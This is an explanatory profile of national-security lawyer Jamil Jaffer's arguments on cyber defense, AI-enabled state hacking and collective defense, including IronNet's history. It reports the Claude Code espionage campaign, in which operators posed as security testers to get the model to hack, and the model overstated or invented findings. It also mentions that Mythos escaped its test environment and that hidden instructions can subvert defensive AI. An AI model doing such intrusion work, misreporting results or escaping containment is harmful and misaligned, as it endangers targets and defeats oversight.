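# Jamil Jaffer on AI and cybersecurity: offense, defense and critical infrastructure

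## Who is Jamil Jaffer, and what is his starting point on cyber defense?

Jamil N. Jaffer is an American national-security lawyer who argues that private companies cannot defend their computer networks alone against foreign governments, and that Washington should stop expecting them to. In 2016 he founded the National Security Institute, a think tank at George Mason University's law school in Virginia, and he still runs it. Cyber defense is only part of his public work. His media appearances in the first half of 2026, as the National Security Institute lists them, were mostly about Iran, and the hearings on the National Security Institute's *Congressional Testimony* page range from Guantánamo to a Supreme Court nomination. But he has come back to the defense of private networks for a decade, often in the same words. (He says so himself: a footnote to his December 2025 Senate statement warns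 that large parts of it come verbatim from earlier testimony.)

His work on cyber policy began in government. According to the curriculum vitae that George Mason University publishes, he led a team of Justice Department lawyers on the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a program of the George W. Bush administration, and then spent a year in the White House counsel's office. From 2011 to 2013 he was senior counsel to the House Intelligence Committee, where the CV says he was "lead architect" of the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA). The committee's chairman recalled his service when Jaffer returned as a witness in May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing to Review Progress* (2026). The House passed CISPA, but it never became law. Congress later enacted a different bill, the Cybersecurity Information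 Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act), which protects companies that share data on cyber threats. The biography on Stanford CISAC's *Jamil Jaffer* page treats the two bills as one, but Jaffer distinguishes them and still complains that the final act left out protections that were in the House bill.

In 2015 Jaffer left a Senate staff job for IronNet, a security startup founded by Keith Alexander, a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency and been the first head of the US military's Cyber Command. Jaffer ran strategy and partnerships there until 2021 and sat on the company's advisory board in 2022 and 2023. Since 2023 he has been a venture partner at Paladin Capital Group, which invests in security companies, and he has held board seats at several security startups. So for most of the time he has made the arguments below, he has had a financial interest in the industry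 whose role he wants to expand.

Jaffer also served briefly on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. He joined in May 2024 as its only institutional venture investor, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Jamil Jaffer Joins DHS and CISA's Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Late that year the board opened an inquiry into a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, citing a wish to stop "the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. One dismissed member said the review was still in its early stages, and a former member expected any successors to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Jaffer's complaint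 that the country has "precious little substantive action to show for this hack" is therefore partly about an inquiry he belonged to. Members of Congress from both parties have since proposed a new board to cover cyber and AI incidents, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

### Spying, disruption and pre-positioning

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, telecommunications, finance and health care. In the United States, most of it is privately owned. Alexander, Jaffer and Brunet (2017) cite an official estimate of 85 percent in *Clear Thinking About Protecting the Nation in the Cyber Domain*.

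A nation-state attacker is a hacking group that works for a government or on its behalf. In *Signal Under Siege* (2025), the Senate statement mentioned above, Jaffer focuses on those working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He says they differ from ordinary criminals mainly in their resources, which he calls "virtually unlimited".

Once inside a network, such a group can spy, copying information while everything keeps running and trying to go unnoticed for as long as possible. Or it can disrupt, stopping the system or wrecking the data on it. Salt Typhoon, the intrusion that the review board was looking into, was spying. Jaffer cites a White House official who counted nine affected telecommunications companies. The hackers took location and call data on a large number of people, many of them around Washington, and probably the actual calls and texts of fewer than 100, but phones kept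 working. By contrast, the 2012 attacks on the Gulf energy industry were disruptive, disabling more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco alone. So was Iran's 2014 attack on the Las Vegas Sands casino company, which Alexander and colleagues call the first publicly reported destructive cyberattack by a state on American soil.

Pre-positioning falls between the two. The attacker gains hidden access in peacetime, does no damage, and keeps the access for a later crisis. The standard example is Volt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign, which US intelligence describes as an effort to set up access to critical infrastructure for use during a conflict. According to the 2025 intelligence assessment that Jaffer quotes, if Beijing thought a major war with the United States was imminent, it might attack infrastructure to slow American decisions, cause panic among the American public and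 hinder troop deployments. In 2019 the director of national intelligence told Congress that Russia was also staging tools to disrupt or damage American infrastructure in a crisis.

For the victim, espionage and attack are hard to separate, because an intruder who can read a system may also be able to break it. US intelligence noted in 2021 that China's espionage against telecommunications firms opened the way to later "intelligence collection, attack, or influence operations". The difference still matters for judging Jaffer, who speaks of a "military-grade assault" on American infrastructure but grants that it does not always aim at destruction. Spying on phone companies is serious, but it isn't much like bombing them, which is the comparison he makes.

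### Missiles on the roof

Jaffer compares cyberattacks to air raids. If Russian bombers attacked the United States, nobody would expect the retailer Target to shoot them down with its own surface-to-air missiles, because defending the country against another country's military is the government's job. But when the same foreign government attacks over the internet, each company has to defend itself alone.

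In the 2017 article, Alexander and colleagues argue that companies can't cope because they lack the capacity, the capability and the authority. The first two are about money and skill, but no amount of spending fixes the third. A company that finds a foreign intelligence service in its network may throw the intruder out, but it may not go after the intruder's own machines. Some people want to let companies "hack back". Alexander and colleagues oppose this because a counterattack on a state could end in physical harm and might well hit the wrong target or go too far, and the company that launched it would probably not bear the consequences. They would leave offense to elected leaders. They accept that this leaves companies unable to strike back, so somebody else has to impose consequences on the attackers.

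Jaffer has kept the image but changed what he uses it to argue. In 2017 it came just before the claim that "that responsibility belongs to the DoD", the Department of Defense. By 2019, in an interview with the technology video channel theCUBE, he had added Walmart and Amazon to the list of stores without missiles and was using the image to explain why companies should pool their defenses, which is what IronNet sold them the means to do. SiliconANGLE's write-up, *Nation-state attacks bring companies and government together to fix security* (2019), also paraphrases him as saying that the country isn't prepared to have the Defense Department police the internet. By December 2025, when he spoke of missiles on the roofs of Target and Walmart warehouses, he was using the image in good part to argue against regulators. He told the senators that it is unrealistic to leave telephone companies to face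 foreign states alone, and worse to penalize them when they lose.

### How far the comparison holds

A bomber has to cross airspace that the government watches and controls, and nothing the store's owner does affects whether it gets through, so the air force can defend a warehouse without touching it. A network intruder comes in through equipment that the company bought and set up, perhaps using a password that an employee reused. Nobody can defend that network without the company's help, because only the company can change the settings. Michael Daniel, who had been President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, made a broader complaint at a conference in February 2017, just before the article came out. He said people picture national cybersecurity as border security, missile defense or nuclear deterrence, and "I think all three of those models are wrong" (OODA Loop, *Current national defense models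 don't work in cyberspace*, 2017). He wasn't answering Jaffer, but his criticism applies to the missile defense model discussed here.

The bomber image suggests a weapon that no shopkeeper could stop, and some intrusions are probably like that. Salt Typhoon doesn't look like a pure case, on evidence that Jaffer himself supplies. The security guidance that American and allied agencies published in response told network operators how to close known vulnerabilities in products from at least three vendors. The carriers promised their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, that they would patch outdated equipment faster, review who has access to what, and switch off outbound connections they didn't need. These measures are closer to locking the loading dock, which we do expect Target to do, than to buying missiles. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, made a similar point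 about AI in September 2026, saying that it has exposed long-standing flaws rather than created new ones, which makes basic upkeep critical (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

Jaffer could fairly reply that a rich and patient attacker who finds one way in blocked will look for another, so upkeep makes an attack harder but can't guarantee that it fails. That seems right, but it supports a narrower claim than the image suggests. It excuses a company that kept up its defenses and was breached anyway, but not one that neglected them, and the image doesn't distinguish between the two. The 2019 version is looser still, because in it Jaffer also objects to companies having to defend themselves against amateurs and criminal gangs, even though stores have always had to deal with burglars.

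The hardest problem is detecting attacks. Radar can follow a bomber without looking inside anyone's building, but spotting an intruder in a company's network generally means examining its traffic, which includes customers' messages and business secrets. A government that watched every private network closely enough to defend it would be surveilling most of the economy. Alexander faced the practical problem of detection when he was in command. "We can't see attacks on our country", he told theCUBE in 2019, and he thought the commercial sector would have to fix this because the government couldn't. The 2017 article also acknowledges that Cyber Command lacked the authority, rules and visibility to defend even the federal government's own systems.

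Detecting an intruder doesn't guarantee much either. In January 2025 the outgoing head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend networks, disclosed that her staff had found the Salt Typhoon hackers on federal networks before the telephone intrusions came to light. They had thought it was a separate campaign and given it another name. Jaffer calls this one of the most stunning revelations of the affair and compares it to the failures to share intelligence before September 11, 2001. He uses it to ask who should be responsible for defense. The episode weakens the case for relying on the government, because the government had detected the hackers on its own networks and the phone companies got no benefit from it.

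Jaffer's texts don't propose that the military take over the defense of private networks. If they did, these objections would probably be fatal. The line about responsibility belonging to the Defense Department is the closest he comes, and the same article asks the incoming president for authority to defend "at least the government" first. It then says that neither government nor industry can protect the relevant systems without close cooperation, and likens faith in either one alone to France's reliance on the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion in 1940. This was close to official policy. The Pentagon's cyber strategy of the time gave the military an "important but limited role", in the words of DSIAC's *Respecting the Digital Rubicon* (2017), covering attacks of national significance rather than everything that might hit a company. In 2025 Jaffer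 still complained that Cyber Command had never received the powers or money to defend the nation, but he acknowledged that Americans don't agree on what the government's role should be, and asked that the government "partner tightly with industry".

The missile comparison illustrates why companies shouldn't have to face foreign states alone, but it is a poor guide to how government and business should divide the work. Jaffer's comparison to air traffic control is more useful for that. Alexander and colleagues wanted government and business to build a shared live picture of threats, similar to the one air traffic controllers use, and Jaffer described IronNet's platform in the same terms in 2019. Controllers see the whole sky and warn pilots about each other, but pilots still fly the planes and airlines still maintain the engines.

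## How does he think AI changes attacks by China and other states?

Jaffer was already arguing in 2017 that companies can't face foreign states alone, so his case doesn't depend on AI. In his December 2025 testimony, he added three claims about AI: states now use it to break into networks; China can use it to combine stolen records with data from apps, and so pick out people to spy on or mislead; and the AI industry is itself a target, along with the computing, electricity and communications networks it runs on. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality, and nearly all of it is about China. The parts of Jaffer's written statement on Russia, Iran and North Korea describe their hackers at length without mentioning AI.

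### The Claude Code campaign

His main example was a few weeks old when he testified. He wrote that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to launch "semi-autonomous hacks" against "nearly three dozen" governments and private organizations. His only source for this is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

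Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Jaffer's figure is therefore the number of attempts, rounded up slightly. A senator who heard only his version could easily have concluded that three dozen organizations had lost data.

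"Semi-autonomous" is a fair description. People chose the targets and got the model to cooperate by posing as security testers at legitimate firms. Anthropic estimates that the AI then did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, from surveying a target's systems to sorting through the data it had taken. It stopped for human approval at a few points, such as before the break-in and before the final choice of data to remove. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

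Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks with the models of 2025.

The 80 to 90 percent figure measures the AI's share of tactical work, and the remainder included choosing the victims and deciding when to go ahead. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, the phone companies' trade association, told the hearing at which Jaffer testified that the AI's share would move toward 100 percent. That may well happen, but one case can't establish a trend. Anthropic named no victims and didn't explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also recommends AI for defense, which it sells. The basic account is probably right, because a company has some reason not to announce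 that spies used its product, but outsiders can't check the numbers from the report. The case is more than a year old. The malware index Malpedia lists more than thirty group labels of the same kind for a September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic, though the labels alone don't show how many belong to states.

Jaffer distinguishes states from ordinary criminals mainly by their resources, but Anthropic concluded that AI can now do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, and that groups with less money and skill could attack on this scale. If so, the gap between states and everyone else narrows. Companies might need more help than before because they would face more capable attackers, but foreign militaries would be less of the reason. Jaffer himself agreed with another witness in April 2025 that AI would "definitely" help attackers who lack capabilities today.

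### Stolen records and app data

Jaffer also quotes the 2025 US intelligence assessment that the Chinese military "probably plans" to use large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude, to "generate information deception attacks, create fake news, imitate personas, and enable attack networks". Only the last use seems to concern intrusion, and its wording is unclear. The others involve deceiving people. The intelligence agencies published the assessment months before the Claude Code case, and they were judging the Chinese military's intentions, not reporting that it had done any of these things.

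Jaffer writes that Chinese government hackers have stolen security clearance files, along with financial, health and travel data on millions of Americans. TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, collected additional data. He argues that China can combine all this and, "powered by AI", use it to "drive future sophisticated intelligence collection and disinformation campaigns".

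A clearance file identifies somebody with access to secrets, and may show debts or relatives abroad. Phone records show whom that person calls and when, and travel records show where they go. An intelligence service learns much more by combining these records, but for millions of people there are far too many for analysts to read. Laura Galante, a former senior US intelligence official, told a U.S. House hearing in April 2025 that AI helps adversaries find patterns in very large datasets and across different kinds of data. She said this could reveal "patterns of life", meaning a person's routines and contacts. Jaffer, who testified at the same hearing, said that the phone hackers could collect details of ordinary Americans' calls and then choose whose conversations to target.

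This claim is about what China could do, and Jaffer's footnote for it cites a brief that former national security officials filed in the Supreme Court's TikTok case. The brief is advocacy, not a finding that China has done it. The Claude Code campaign offers somewhat better evidence. The hackers had the AI search one technology company's internal data for proprietary information and rank the results by their value to an intelligence service. Ranking people instead of company data would be a similar task, so the capability is probably real, though Jaffer cites no case in which China used AI to single out an American from combined records. The part of the claim about disinformation is weaker. Knowing a lot about people might make it easier to mislead them, but he offers no evidence that it does.

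### AI companies and the networks they use

Jaffer says AI is itself a target. He says hostile states try to steal American technology "at huge scale," stop the United States from building the computing infrastructure that AI needs, and cut off the data for training models. They also, he says, threaten the power supply and communications networks. He doesn't name any AI company as a victim.

Jaffer's claim about theft has the most support. According to the intelligence assessment he quotes, China has stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies on three continents, and as many as 80 percent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021 involved Chinese entities. Those figures cover every industry. The Claude Code hackers targeted major technology corporations, but Anthropic hasn't named the corporations. Jaffer gives no example of a state cutting off access to training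 data.

At the December hearing, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked whether the United States could win a race with China while hacks of U.S. phone networks kept leaking American intellectual property. Jaffer answered "No." In his written statement, he argued that any technology, however secure, stops being secure once it is connected to "a weakly defended network."

That is too strong, because people use encryption so that they can communicate over networks they don't trust. Senator Maria Cantwell reminded the hearing that the FBI and CISA told Americans to use encrypted messaging after the Salt Typhoon intrusions. An AI company that encrypts its traffic properly doesn't lose its models just because a spy gets into a phone company's router. The spy might still learn whom the company's engineers call, which would help with recruiting or blackmailing them. And if an attacker shut the network down,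 customers couldn't reach AI services, since most of them run in distant data centers. Jaffer's warning about weak networks applies more to disruption and spying on staff than to the theft Luján asked about.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The two Chinese campaigns Jaffer relies on most, Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning and Salt Typhoon's spying through phone companies, are poor evidence of how AI changes attacks. Neither Jaffer nor the official findings he quotes attribute either campaign to AI, and he introduces both as threats that came to light long before the Claude Code case.

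Jaffer describes Volt Typhoon as an effort to put "destructive capabilities" in place, while the intelligence agencies more carefully describe it as an effort to gain access. An attacker could use that access to cause destruction, but would first have to work out what to break. Jaffer's wording suggests that the means of destruction are already in place.

The Salt Typhoon hackers copied call records and information about surveillance requests that American law enforcement had made under court orders, according to an FBI statement that Jaffer quotes. Cantwell said this let Beijing learn which suspected Chinese spies the United States was wiretapping. The group had been operating worldwide since at least 2021 and had also broken into hotel and transport systems. In December 2025 Jaffer told the senators that it might still be inside American phone networks.

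The senators and witnesses disagreed about how the hackers got in. Cantwell blamed neglect, citing equipment that nobody had updated in years, weak passwords, and router flaws that the companies had left open although fixes had been available for seven years. Mayer, speaking for the industry, said the hackers had used exceptional stealth to get past advanced defenses. Neither explanation requires AI, and neither did the capabilities that American intelligence described in 2019, before today's language models existed. It judged that China could disrupt a gas pipeline for days to weeks, and that Russia could interrupt an electricity distribution network for at least a few hours.

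The Typhoon campaigns show how much damage a patient state can threaten by ordinary means. They don't show that AI makes such attacks more common or more successful, and citing them as evidence for that makes the claim seem better supported than it is.

They don't prove that the hackers worked without AI, either. A victim sees commands arriving on its machines but often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote them. Anthropic knew because the hackers were using its model and it could see their requests. If a state ran a downloadable model on its own computers, no AI company would have a record of those requests, so the known cases are probably an undercount, though outsiders can't say by how much.

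### "Deeply overwrought"

In July 2024 Jaffer said that treating AI like a pathogen or a nuclear weapon was "deeply overwrought". The comparison matters for policy because governments strictly control who may have pathogens and nuclear weapons.

AI had done little in hacking by then. An AI model first discovered a previously unknown software flaw that same year, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Through most of 2025, the reported finds were still in single or double digits. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

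Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. It could also chain several flaws into one attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* says engineers could wake up to a complete, working exploit. The model had also escaped its test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it did so. Anthropic didn't release it to the public, but gave a version called Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations so they could find and fix flaws first. It named this arrangement Project Glasswing.

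*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, from the security research institute BISI, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute called Mythos a step change and found it to be the first model to complete a 32-step exercise. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a warning.

Anthropic's decision to withhold a model because of what people could do with it partly resembles the treatment that Jaffer called overwrought. But a company made that choice, not a government, and it soon released a model of the same class. Claude Fable 5 became available for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Nobody sells pathogens for general use, even with safeguards. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a hacking model is also directly useful to the people it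 threatens, because they can run it on their own software before an attacker does.

Mythos is therefore good evidence that some AI models need restricted access, but much weaker evidence for the nuclear comparison. It isn't clear that Jaffer ever thought no model needed restricting. In December 2025 he wanted the government to intervene in innovation only very rarely, in "limited and clear cases", which leaves some room for restricting a model like this one. His recorded view predates these models, so it isn't a judgment on them.

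### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Jaffer has said fairly consistently that AI helps both attackers and defenders. In April 2025 he called its effect "a mixed bag" and compared hacking to football, where the offense always has a slight edge. He thought AI would increase that edge but also strengthen defenders. In December he told the senators that defenders can at most hope to keep up, and that AI would let the defense "get just as good". In written answers afterward he called the likely outcome "significantly more nuanced" than a win for attackers, because AI would allow rapid responses and occasionally put defenders ahead.

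These remarks mix up whether AI will make both attackers and defenders better with whether defenders will keep up. AI can improve both sides and still leave defenders worse off if attackers improve faster. Jaffer has good grounds for saying that both will improve. He concedes that AI may widen the attackers' lead, but then says he is confident that defenders will keep up, and he gives little evidence for this beyond a general faith in American investment and innovation. That view is also convenient for an investor in security companies, although it may still be correct.

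Jaffer was uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and better-informed people haven't settled the question since. Joyce (2026), who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House hearing in June that AI had profoundly affected cybersecurity for both defenders and attackers. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has testified that it is unclear which side gains more.

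An attacker can use a newly found flaw at once and needs only one way in, while a defender has to write a fix that everyone who runs the software must then install. AI makes flaws easier for both sides to find and can help write the fix, but it doesn't by itself get an old router replaced. Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and BISI reports that fixes followed. A browser maker can send such fixes to its users over the internet within days. If a phone company has left a known flaw open for seven years, finding new ones faster helps only the people trying to break in.

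## How would AI-assisted collective defense protect critical infrastructure, and has it worked?

Jaffer's main remedy for companies that face foreign states alone is collective defense, in which many organizations share signs of attack as they appear, so that what one sees helps protect the rest. IronNet, his former employer, sold a product built on this idea. The company told investors in 2022 that ideally the government would defend the country's networks much as it guards against missiles, but that this would probably mean limiting Americans' freedom online. IronNet's view was that companies would therefore have to watch for attacks themselves, and it would connect them.

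This product's AI used machine learning to pick out unusual network traffic. It had little in common with the language-model agents of 2026, which can read a program's code, find a flaw and draft a fix.

### From one odd signal to a shared warning

Older security tools mostly look for known threats, such as a particular malicious file or internet address, so an attacker can evade them by changing the file or address. In 2016 IronNet launched IronDefense, which looked for suspicious behavior instead. Sensors collected traffic on a customer's network, and the software modeled normal activity there and flagged departures from it. If a computer in a power company's control room started sending a little data to an unfamiliar server every night, IronDefense could flag the traffic even if nobody had ever reported the server.

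Large networks produce a lot of odd traffic, and most of it is harmless. IronDefense therefore scored each anomaly for risk, imitating the checks an experienced analyst would make. The customer's analysts then decided which alerts to investigate.

Through IronDome, launched in 2018, customers who agreed to share sent their anomalies, with names removed, to a common system that looked for the same behavior elsewhere. If a second utility had seen the same nightly connections, IronDome warned every member of the group and passed along what other members' analysts had concluded about the connections. A group could be an industry, a state or one company's suppliers. If the pattern pointed to a foreign government, members could choose to tell their own government.

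SiliconANGLE paraphrased Jaffer as comparing IronDome to an air traffic controller's screen. A controller's radar shows every plane, but IronDome showed only what members' own detectors had flagged. An intruder who used a stolen password and kept to an employee's usual habits might never have appeared. An intruder who got in before the company installed IronDefense might also have been missed, because the software could have learned the intruder's traffic as normal. That is a serious gap in defending against pre-positioning, in which the attacker aims to go unnoticed.

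### Why a second alert is worth so much

The numbers in this example are invented. Three power companies each see the same million patterns of network activity, and one pattern in 10,000 is an attack. Each company's detector flags 90 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless patterns.

The million patterns include only 100 attacks, so the first company gets 90 correct alerts mixed in with nearly 10,000 false ones. Its analysts would have to work through more than a hundred alerts to find one attack.

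| Companies whose detectors fire | Real attacks | Harmless patterns | Chance that it is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | about 100 | about 45% |
| Three | 73 | about 1 | about 99% |

Requiring an alert from one more company removes 99 percent of the remaining false alarms but only 10 percent of the remaining attacks. A company working alone could also cut its false alarms by making its detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. Pooling alerts has the same drawback, since a group that waited for three alerts would miss 27 of the 100 attacks. Pooling also doesn't help a company that is the only target.

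The calculation also assumes that the three detectors make their mistakes independently, and they probably don't, because they run the same software on similar networks. If a supplier sends all three companies an update that makes their machines contact a new server, all three detectors may fire at once without an attack. If just 1 in 100 of the first company's false alarms has a shared cause like this, about 100 false alarms will trigger all three detectors, compared with 73 real attacks. The chance that a triple alert is real then falls from 99 percent to about 42 percent.

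The group can't ignore odd behavior just because it follows a software update, so someone has to investigate it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, so defenders needed to look for the same odd behavior in many places at once. IronDome's sharing of analysts' conclusions should have helped, since one analyst who recognized a harmless update could spare everyone else the work, though a wrong conclusion would have spread just as fast.

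### Who joined, and what they got

IronNet seems to have done best with electric utilities. In 2022 it told investors that its customers included eight of the ten largest American energy companies by revenue, a hedge fund, a bank, two branches of the US military and government bodies in Britain and Singapore. It was also building a group for the space industry. According to an IronNet case study, American Electric Power, which has 5.5 million customers, shared anonymized threat data with other utilities and government partners. IronNet announced that in January 2022 the New York Power Authority, the country's largest state-owned power organization, extended the service to the municipal utilities and cooperatives it supplies.

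IronNet's *Keeping the lights on with collective defense*, a customer story about the utility Southern Company, compares collective defense to the help that utilities from across North America send to restore power after an ice storm. Large utilities with security experts would help small ones in the same way. But unlike a visiting repair crew, a warning doesn't fix the problem, and a small utility may have nobody who can. IronNet also sold round-the-clock monitoring by its own staff, which would have filled some of that gap for customers who could pay.

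By the end of January 2022, IronNet had 88 subscribing customers, up from 27 a year earlier, though some may not have shared data through IronDome. Its recurring revenue rose by only 23 percent that year, so the average customer was paying much less. That is a bad sign for the business but a fairly good one for collective defense, which needs small organizations as well as large ones. Still, IronNet had reached very few of what it thought were more than 100,000 potential members.

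There is very little evidence that the sharing stopped attacks. According to the American Electric Power case study, it made responses faster and more relevant, but the study gives no figures for either. In February 2022 a testing company, SE Labs, gave IronNet its top rating for detection, but that is evidence about the detector on one network and doesn't show whether IronDome ever warned a second company in time. To judge the sharing, one would want to know how many attacks a member stopped because of another member's alert, how much earlier it stopped them, and how many matches were false. Those numbers don't seem to be public.

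### IronNet's bankruptcy

IronNet joined the New York Stock Exchange in August 2021 by merging with a company that was already listed. The deal valued it at $1.2 billion, according to CRN's *IronNet Lays Off 35 Percent Of Staff, Raises ‘Going Concern’ Red Flag*. Its revenue for the year to January 2022 was $27.5 million, slightly less than the year before, and it used up $83.7 million in cash. It had $47.7 million left, enough for about seven months at that rate. In April 2022 a shareholder sued, alleging that the company had misled investors about its prospects, which IronNet denied. IronNet cut 17 percent of its staff that June. About a year after the listing, it announced it would cut another 35 percent and warned that its money might not last twelve months.

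The investment firm C5 Capital, already a major shareholder, joined a rescue that would take IronNet off the stock exchange and appoint a new chief executive, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The rescue failed, and on September 29, 2023, IronNet dismissed its remaining 104 employees and shut down, according to ABI's *Cybersecurity Company Founded by Ex-NSA Director Files for Bankruptcy*. It expected to liquidate, but two weeks later it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganize. It listed $77,000 in assets and $33.8 million in debts, according to Bloomberg Law's *IronNet, Cyber Firm Once Run by Ex-Spy Chief, Files Bankruptcy* (2023).

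IronNet's reorganization took effect in February 2024, according to the court-docket tracker ElevenFlo, and the company said it had emerged as a private business and was still developing its products. Its secured lenders took nearly 90 percent of the shares, according to *IronNet emerges from chapter 11*, by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented them. Accounts conflict on whether IronNet later shut down. The security expert Bruce Schneier titled an October 2024 post *IronNet Has Shut Down*, but a reader replied with a Newsweek article describing it as a smaller private business that was still operating.

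Most of this reflects IronNet spending far more than it earned, which would have ruined a company with a good idea too. But according to SecurityWeek's summary of an Associated Press investigation from October 2024, some people also blamed the collapse partly on "questionable business practices" and "subpar offerings". If IronNet's detectors were poor, we can learn little from its record about what sharing between good ones could do.

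IronNet's history gives two reasons to doubt collective defense, at least as a product sold by one startup. The first members of a warning network pay to join something nearly empty, so the seller has to spend heavily on recruiting before it has much to sell. A government agency or an industry body might be able to wait longer for the network to grow. Members also depend on the seller. By the time of its bankruptcy, IronNet had lost access to customer data held by Amazon's cloud service, and a judge had to approve an agreement to restore it. Power companies shouldn't rely on an early-warning system that can stop working because a vendor has run out of money.

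So the bankruptcy doesn't refute collective defense, but IronNet didn't show that it works either. Others have kept making the case for it. For example, the program in Aspen Digital's *2026 Aspen Cyber Summit* (2026) included a session called "No One Defends Alone".

### Why companies hold back

In 2019 Jaffer said companies were increasingly realizing they had "no choice but to work together". IronNet was more cautious with its investors, telling them that people had long accepted information sharing in theory but found it very difficult in practice, and that companies were reluctant to share even when they knew the advantages.

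Legal risk is one reason companies hesitate to share data about attacks. A company that reports an intrusion may give evidence to a regulator or to customers who want to sue, and the data may include personal information it has no right to pass on. The 2015 sharing act gives some protection, but IronNet still warned that companies saw sharing with governments as risky.

Companies also want to keep intrusions secret from the public and from competitors. IronDome removed company names, which helps more in a large group than in a small one. IronNet's space group had five companies. If one reported an attack on a lunar lander's control system, the other four could probably guess which company it was.

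Collective defense is also prone to free riding. The company that finds an attack has paid for the analysts and taken the legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to others, including its rivals. Each member would do best if everyone else shared and it only received. IronDome automated sharing for members that agreed to it, which saved labor, but an analyst still had to spend time writing a useful explanation of an alert.

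Security teams already get more alerts than they can check. Matching should help by moving the alerts most likely to be attacks to the top of the list, but only if members trust the matches. They may stop checking them after a few false alarms caused by software updates.

### Finding the flaws first

The largest efforts to use AI for cyber defense in 2026 start earlier, with the flaws that attackers use to get in. They resemble Jaffer's model in some ways, but that isn't evidence that he was involved in them.

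Project Glasswing, the early release of Mythos Preview to selected organizations, lets one organization's work protect many others, because everyone who uses a program benefits when its maker fixes it. IronDome couldn't warn anybody until an attacker had done something suspicious on a member's network, so its warnings depended on some member being targeted first. Finding flaws in advance can protect organizations before any of them is attacked. It also avoids much of the secrecy problem, since a software maker can publish a fix without revealing that anyone has been attacked.

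A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is before everyone has installed it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can repair them. A fix also doesn't remove an intruder already inside the network or stop one with a stolen password. Somebody still has to watch the network for those intruders, so finding flaws supplements what IronNet was trying to do.

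The open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others published on August 27, 2026, uses language closer to Jaffer's own. It had more than 100 signatories that day (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*) and more than 200 by September 1. Like Jaffer, it calls on companies and governments to share threat intelligence and "impose costs on attackers". It also calls on every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes work, and on AI companies to provide models, money and practical help. Some of the signatories sell these models, so, like IronNet, they are recommending something they sell.

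The letter proposes judging progress by how many organizations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work, but it sets no binding targets. Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, argues that corporate customers should enforce these measures themselves by asking their suppliers about them. The same measures would have been useful for assessing IronNet, but its customer count only partly shows how many organizations were protected, and it doesn't show how quickly they contained attacks or whether fixes worked.

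A US executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury Department in charge of a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily work together to find, confirm and fix software flaws. This is probably the nearest thing in the 2026 plans to the controller's screen, though it tracks flaws rather than intruders. The government is also helping operators use AI models on their own systems. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that this effort was "functioning well", according to Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*. At the same event, the head of USTelecom said that the models' effectiveness had increased "to a stunning degree" in six months. Neither gave figures in Starks's account. CSIS found that AI speeds up monitoring and some repairs, but that the best results still came from pilots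 and controlled settings.

These tools also bring a risk that IronDefense mostly didn't, because an AI agent with permission to change settings could mistakenly shut down a pump, while a detector's mistake wastes an analyst's time or misses an attack. CSIS describes attackers using hidden instructions to make defensive AI systems reveal private information or even help with the attack. Cairncross told chief executives to find out which agents were running on their systems and what those agents were allowed to access.

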